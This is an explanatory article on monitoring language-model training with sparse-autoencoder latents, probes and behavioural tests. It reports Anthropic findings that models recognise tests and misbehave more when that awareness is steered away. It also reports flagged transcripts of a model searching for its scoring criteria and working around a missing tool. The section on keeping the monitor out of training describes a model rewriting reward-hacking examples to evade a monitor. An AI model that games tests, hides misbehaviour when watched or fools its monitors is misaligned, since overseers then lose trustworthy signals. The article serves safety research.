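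Waiting for a second reading to confirm each change delays every alert by one checkpoint and misses changes that appear and vanish between readings. A change at the last checkpoint has no later reading to confirm it, so the developer would have to save an extra checkpoint or test the latent directly.

### What should follow an alert

Several latents often move for the same reason, such as a change in how the model handles chat formatting, so software should first group alerts that come from the same tokens. The remaining steps go from quick checks to slower ones:

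1. Check whether the dictionary still reconstructs the affected tokens well. If it doesn't, refresh it before interpreting the alert.
2. Have someone with interpretability experience read the passages where the latent changed, at both checkpoints.
3. Steer the later checkpoint with the latent, using other latents as controls, and run behavioural tests designed for the suspected change.
4. Search the recent training data and tasks for a cause.
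5. Give the result to someone with the authority to pause the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the data.

The engineers in charge of the run are useful first readers of alerts because they know what changed in the data that week, but they also have an interest in the run continuing. A second reader from outside the team should see every alert from a watched latent, including those the engineers dismissed. Before training, the developer should decide who can order a pause and how long an alert may stay unread. Training can usually continue while an alert is unread because the checkpoint is on disk, but a delay is riskier if employees are already using the model.

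### What Anthropic has published about production models

#### Claude Sonnet 4.5: two saved checkpoints

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a fixed-dictionary comparison of a production model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. They then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model by averaging each latent's activation over all tokens in several sets of prompts and ranking the latents by how much their averages had increased.

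Four of the latents that rose suggested the model increasingly represented test scenarios as artificial. The table shows where they ranked on four tests that tempt the model to misbehave. A dash means the latent was not in the top ten.

| Latent | Synthetic scenarios | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
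| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

For the synthetic scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The latents hardly changed on pretraining text. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but most of that change was in latents for the conversation format.

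The four latents fill 10 of the 40 places in these lists. Others went to latents for punctuation in data files, fragments of words and Japanese characters. A latent for sexual roleplay ranked first in the list for financial crimes and appeared in two other lists, and the card does not explain why. The ranking was therefore a good way to find candidates, but a person still had to decide which ones mattered.

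To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Anthropic steered the final model away from 14 directions related to artificial or test situations, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents, including the four in the table. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of a real and a fictional scenario.

Without steering, the model's responses included remarks that it was being tested in over 80% of 100 synthetic scenarios, and it misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common, and for some directions it also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random latents of the same length reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any steering.

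Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent of 50 prompts on the research sabotage test, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on the financial crimes test. An earlier checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and in some cases misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers infer that the model became better behaved during training partly because it recognised tests more readily, and partly for other reasons.

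The latents were much less useful for predicting individual responses. In a sample of 1,000 responses from the earlier checkpoint, they only weakly separated good from bad behaviour among the responses that did not mention a test. A latent can have a measurable causal effect and still be unreliable for flagging bad behaviour in a single transcript.

Anthropic also compared the models without a dictionary, using logit diff amplification. This method exaggerates the difference between two models' token scores (logits) before choosing each token:

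$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the new model, and setting $\alpha=1$ doubles the difference. Amplifying the difference made the model say more often that it was in a test, and often earlier in its response.

In this case, the researchers had also seen the trend in the model's behaviour, as it mentioned tests more often as training went on. The SAE showed which representations had grown and provided directions for steering. Because the researchers used it to compare two saved checkpoints afterwards, it could not have alerted anyone during the run or shown when the change took place. They recommend making audits of model internals a standard part of testing before release.

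#### Claude Mythos Preview: transcripts from post-training

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes something closer to continuous monitoring. Anthropic chose SAE latents for concepts that included deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task). It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged any in which a latent's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

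A limit like this produces many alerts even when nothing is wrong. Each latent flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so 50 independent latents would together flag 39% of them. Anthropic therefore had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discard those where a latent had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model writing fiction. Researchers then read the most concerning groups.

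In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, and a latent for strategic manipulation fired. In another, a bug in the training task had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt fired as the model planned this. The solution was valid, but the researchers worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as morally important. An alert can therefore reveal a fault in the training task that would not show in the final score.

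Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring had found, so at least some of the monitoring happened early enough to act on. According to the card, this was the company's first use of the method at this scale. The card gives examples but not rates of false and missed alerts. Unlike a checkpoint comparison, the monitoring flags individual transcripts and does not measure how a latent's activation changes during training.

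The researchers had less success explaining changes over post-training. The causal effects of individual latents often changed between checkpoints, and a latent's effect under steering had no clear relationship to how much its activation had shifted. This is a serious problem for a watch-list, because a latent can keep its label and activation while its influence on behaviour changes. Repeating the steering test for watched latents at the end of each stage would reveal such changes.

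A rise in a worrying latent can be a good sign. When Anthropic strongly amplified a latent for unsafe code, the model more often stopped and refused instead of searching for login credentials it had not been given. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, but stronger amplification made it less likely. The researchers suggest that such latents represent both the action and the fact that it is wrong. An alert from one of these latents should therefore lead to a behavioural test before anyone concludes that the model has become more dangerous.

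In some cases, searching the training data for phrases from the unwanted behaviour was enough to find the cause. This search needs no dictionary, so it makes sense to try it early.

#### Later models

Anthropic used the same kind of transcript monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, quotes the card's finding that steering away from evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in recent earlier models. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. If this trend continues, behavioural tests will become less reliable on their own.

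Using SAEs to investigate a finished model is separate from using them to compare checkpoints during training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE latents among several interpretability methods that Anthropic tried as practical tools for examining the model's behaviour. Such investigations can influence the decision to release a model, but they happen too late to change its training run.

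### SAEs, linear probes and behavioural tests

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs belong in routine monitoring. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed in kind from the training examples. Linear probes did better and needed little compute. Other attempts to apply SAEs had also failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. The team announced that it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research for the moment, but it did not abandon the method altogether. Two of its members, McDougall and Conmy, led the work on Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

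Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers that read SAE latents with simpler ones. The SAE classifiers did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong baseline for comparison.

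These studies mostly test SAEs on questions chosen in advance. Training a probe for deception requires labelled examples of deception, and the resulting probe does not measure sycophancy. A dictionary measures thousands of directions that nobody had to specify. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for other tasks, and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranking is a modest example, because latents for fake content reached the top ten without anyone selecting them first.

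This defence applies to discovery but not to watch-lists. Once the developer has decided to watch for deception, a probe is the natural choice, and it can use the same activations as the dictionary with almost no extra compute. The dictionary's ability to find unknown changes also depends on how many of the model's features it covers. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. If dictionaries trained on real models miss a similar share, the absence of alerts is very weak evidence that nothing changed.

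Probes can be unreliable too. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to find a direction for evaluation awareness. Its readings were somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with those from a second method, in which a trained model describes activations in words. A probe trained on one checkpoint can also fail on another if directions rotate between them. Retraining it on the same labelled examples fixes this, though the new probe may rely on different information.

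Behavioural tests measure what a developer ultimately cares about, and their results are easier to interpret. But they miss behaviour that the test prompts don't trigger, and reading the model's written reasoning only partly makes up for this. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that such monitoring cannot catch reasoning the model never writes down.

The most sensible approach is to run probes and behavioural tests for known concerns at every checkpoint, and use the dictionary mainly to find new ones. A developer can then judge the dictionary by how many confirmed changes it finds that the other methods missed, and how many hours of reading each one takes. If it finds no such changes over several training runs, the developer should stop the routine readings.

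### Keeping the monitor out of training

A developer who finds that a latent for deception has become more active may want to penalise that latent in training. This would lower its activation, but might not make the model less deceptive.

Suppose the monitor's reading is $m=h+e$, where $h$ is the harmful tendency and $e$ is everything else that affects the reading, such as the exact direction in which the model represents deception. A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of $m$ rewards a reduction in either part. Let reducing $h$ by $u$ cost $k_h u^2/2$ in performance on the training task, and reducing $e$ by $v$ cost $k_e v^2/2$. Training then minimises

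$$\tfrac{1}{2}k_h u^2+\tfrac{1}{2}k_e v^2-\lambda(u+v)$$

which gives $u=\lambda/k_h$ and $v=\lambda/k_e$. The share of the fall in the reading that reflects a real improvement is

$$\frac{u}{u+v}=\frac{k_e}{k_h+k_e}$$

If $k_e$ is a ninth of $k_h$, only 10% of the fall in the reading is real. A fall would have been evidence of a safer model before the developer trained against the reading, but afterwards the developer would see one whether or not the model had become safer, so the reading is no longer an independent check. Even if the harmful tendency does decrease, the developer needs another measurement to know by how much.

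Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment that shows how much this kind of pressure can weaken a monitor. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. A single attempt lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still rated every example as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the examples rated below severe. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hostile because it does not train against this monitor. The monitor in this experiment reads transcripts, but an SAE latent has no obvious protection against the same pressure.

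Using the signal indirectly can weaken it too. If a developer tries twenty versions of a fix and keeps the one with the lowest reading, the choice favours versions that happen to affect the monitor more than the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues used their SAE more directly in their reinforcement-learning runs, to help determine which tokens received credit. That may be a good way to train a model, but it makes the same SAE a poor tool for auditing the result.

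Anthropic reports that it did not train Claude Mythos Preview against monitors of activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. Filters with access to that reasoning selected some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. When a monitor finds a problem, the company looks for the root cause, builds a small separate test that reproduces the problem, tries fixes against that test, and trains on data unlike both the test's and the monitor's. It doesn't use the original monitor to develop the fix, so the monitor can still show whether the fix worked.

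A developer using a dictionary can follow the same rule by choosing a fix with a separate behavioural test and checking the watched latents only afterwards. A second dictionary trained with another seed does not fully replace this precaution, because both dictionaries take the same activations as input, and a change that hides a feature from one may hide it from the other.
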